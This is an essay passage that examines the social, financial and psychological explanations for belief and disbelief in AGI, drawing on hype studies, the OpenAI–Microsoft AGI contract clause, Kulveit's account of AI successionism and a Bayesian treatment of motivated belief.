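Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast about computer chips is the usual example of a prediction that came true partly because people believed it. Chip companies planned around it because each assumed its competitors would. Belief doesn't make everything possible, though. In the 1960s governments and airlines expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service.

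There is extra pressure to build AGI because whoever gets it first might gain an enormous advantage. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first. If everyone accepts that somebody will build AGI, each company has a reason to hurry, and their hurry then looks like proof that AGI was inevitable.

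Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the lasting excitement to "deep hype". Ordinary hype rises for a few years and ends in disappointment, whereas deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check that promise now, so money and attention keep arriving. Promoters of a drug like insulin have little to fall back on if it fails to do its one job, but promoters of a machine that will do everything can always point to something else it will do. Such a promise suits venture capitalists, who back companies that make no profit yet but may grow enormously. Some of them also claim to be protecting humanity's future, which can make a risky investment look like a duty.

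This fits promises about the year 2100 better than it fits the actual forecasts. Anyone could check Elon Musk's forecast about 2025, for example, as soon as the year ended. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which is the point in dispute. A technology can attract wild speculation and still arrive. Britain's railways were built even though many people who invested in them in the 1840s lost their savings.

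In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven argues that AGI has everything a conspiracy theory needs: a scheme flexible enough to survive failure, a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He admits that the analogy is imperfect and that the field's results are real and often astonishing.

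One of Heaven's sources, Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, began his career studying an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that every death was a kind of suicide. Heaven compares this to the summer of 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people and believers moved their predicted dates for AGI further away. But an honest forecaster would also change a prediction after bad news. The Arizona group is a warning because its members never became less sure of their beliefs.

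Heaven's best evidence is a remark by an unnamed AI executive, who said that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. The executive explained that if it were any further off, companies couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well, and if it were already here, there would be no point in joining. A company's predicted date for AGI therefore also helps it recruit.

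Bender and Hanna, in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, present talk of AGI as marketing that serves the companies selling AI. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that even warnings of doom inspire awe that attracts funding, though it grants that many who give them are sincere. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. The financial explanation doesn't require anyone to be insincere, because investors can choose founders who are honestly overoptimistic, so catching someone in a lie would be the wrong way to test it.

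### From forecast to contract

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft show how far a promise of AGI can shape real decisions. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to building AGI for everyone's benefit. When Microsoft invested the following year, OpenAI wanted the money without handing over the thing it had promised to humanity, so the two companies wrote AGI into the contract:

| Date | What reaching AGI would change | Who would decide |
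| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not cover it | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | The same, but only for a system able to make about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to secret research methods, but keep its rights to models and products until 2032 | An independent panel of experts |
| 2026 | Nothing | Nobody |

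The clause had effects long before anyone claimed to have built AGI. It let OpenAI tell its staff and the public that a non-profit would control AGI, while Microsoft's computers trained the models leading to it. As those models improved, Microsoft risked losing its licence if OpenAI's board announced that it had reached AGI. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The 2025 agreement took the power to declare AGI away from OpenAI. The 2026 revision set OpenAI's payments to run until 2030 whatever its technology could do, and in September Brockman told a reporter that the term AGI no longer triggered anything.

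Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mainly suit the financial arrangements or the mystique of the people who offer them. The history of this clause supports that, since the $100 billion figure measures sales, and a company could in principle reach it by selling video games. The companies may still have believed AGI was possible, as Microsoft is unlikely to have bargained so hard over a clause it was sure could never apply. But Microsoft may have feared a false declaration of AGI as much as a true one, so the bargaining is weak evidence about whether AGI was near.

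### Comfort

Jan Kulveit's explanation is about successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he sets aside whether the view is true and asks why it might spread. He begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict:

1. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it might destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good.
2. Progress in AI is sad to think about even without a catastrophe, because it may make people's skills and achievements matter less.
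3. People want to be on the winning side, and they have learned that technology usually makes life better.
4. An idea that resolves these tensions will spread, whether or not it is true.
5. Successionism resolves all of them. The builder becomes a hero, history is on her side, and the future will be good.

According to Kulveit, the ideas behind the belief were already in circulation. Writers had compared AIs to children, condemned prejudice against other species, and described humans as violent apes. Chatbots may now spread softer versions of the belief, since some talk to users about partnership or cosmic evolution.

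If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among those closest to building AGI, where the tension should be strongest, and should grow as AGI gets nearer. Nobody seems to have done a survey to test this. Jasmine Sun, who knows many of these people, doesn't think the view is common inside the companies. That could still fit Kulveit's account, because he says most builders relieve the tension in more ordinary ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. Hans Moravec is harder to explain, because he was already welcoming humanity's retirement in the 1980s, when robots had trouble crossing a room and there was much less to feel guilty about.

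The psychology of rationalisation is also less secure than it once looked. In a classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel they chose to are expected to change their minds more, because they have no other excuse for writing it. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated this with nearly 4,900 participants and found no clear difference in how much people changed their minds, whether or not they had been given a choice. People surely do rationalise, but it is hard to predict when they will.

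Other readers objected to the whole approach. One critic, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, commented that Kulveit could have made much the same argument about AI safety, since people who warn of disaster also get to be heroes with an important secret. The critic called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and described the essay as a new weapon in a fight between two sets of ideas. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in doom and had begun making notes on them. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, that is a good reason to be careful with such explanations, because they would weaken true beliefs as well as false ones.

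Kulveit included some direct arguments against successionism in an appendix. One is that wiser people could still choose a handover later, which would be a good argument even if every successionist had reached the view through calm reflection.

### When an explanation counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Daydreams are a very unreliable source of chemistry, but experiments have shown that benzene is a ring.

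Origins do matter when we are relying on someone's word. Then we need to know whether she would have believed the same thing if it were false. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(belief if true) / P(belief if false)

The last part compares how likely someone is to believe a claim when it is true with how likely she is to believe it when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is an even chance of AGI within five years. You then learn what one researcher thinks:

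| Researcher | Chance she believes it if true | Chance she believes it if false | Your estimate after hearing that she believes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stake in the answer | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Owns shares in an AI company | 60% | 50% | about 55% |
| Believes only because it is comforting | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AGI is coming, and then meet a believer who has a motive for believing it. At most, her motive makes her opinion worthless as evidence, which leaves your estimate at 50%. Her opinion would lower your estimate only if she were more likely to believe the claim when it was false. So an explanation of why people believe in AGI can remove a reason for believing in it, but it is very rarely a reason to think that AGI isn't coming.

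How much a believer's motive weakens a claim depends on what other evidence there is. Jensen Huang sells AI chips, so his announcement that AGI has arrived is weak evidence. But when a program checks a mathematical proof, nobody's financial interest or fear of death affects the result. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are somewhere in between. He left Google to give them, which makes a financial motive less likely, though people can also want attention or a clear conscience.

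Kulveit's explanation could weaken successionism more, because no experiment can show that it would be good for AI to replace us. People have only arguments and their own sense of what matters, so it is important to know what shaped that sense. The same applies to successionism's opponents, since evolution would have made us attached to human survival whether or not it mattered independently of our feelings. Bernard Williams could accept this because he never claimed that humans mattered from the point of view of the universe. Anyone who claims that human beings matter more than any possible machine, regardless of what people feel, has the same problem as the successionist.

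### Disbelief has its motives too

When Heaven suggested to the AI researcher David Krueger that AGI was an article of faith, Krueger called that "completely backwards". He thinks the people relying on faith are those who are sure it won't happen. Each explanation for belief in AGI has a counterpart that could also explain disbelief. Many religions teach that humans have something no machine could have. Believing that AI is a confidence trick relieves the fear of becoming obsolete at least as well as successionism does, without requiring anyone to accept handing the Earth over to AI. Sceptics also sell books and hold gatherings, including a first conference on hype studies in Barcelona in September 2025. Lazar accuses Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. If he is right, others may be reluctant to voice doubts about the sceptical case.

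Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) is an example of openly political disbelief. It says that AI is "not intelligent at all" and connects the wish to measure intelligence with eugenics and with the "fascist leanings" of Silicon Valley's leaders. It argues that readers should worry about the damage that bad AI is doing now. None of this makes its conclusion false, and some of its complaints, such as that chatbots invent facts, are easy to check. But it also argues that AGI is suspect because nobody can agree on what intelligence is. Anyone could make that argument no matter what machines could do, so it isn't evidence of how close they are to AGI.

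Some believers are just as hard to persuade. Fisher and Severini point out that when Vinge first predicted the singularity in 1983, he was more certain that it would happen than how, and said the details were "not important". They think that belief and disbelief in AGI rest more on assumptions about history and progress than on technical knowledge. That seems right about Vinge, but it understates how much people have learned from watching the machines. Researchers brought their forecasts forward in 2023 because of what they had seen AI do, not because their view of history had changed.

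People are most worth listening to when they report something they didn't want or expect, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. Ben Goertzel told Heaven that he doesn't see AGI in today's language models, though he has every reason to, since he has spent about thirty years trying to build it and helped to make the term famous.
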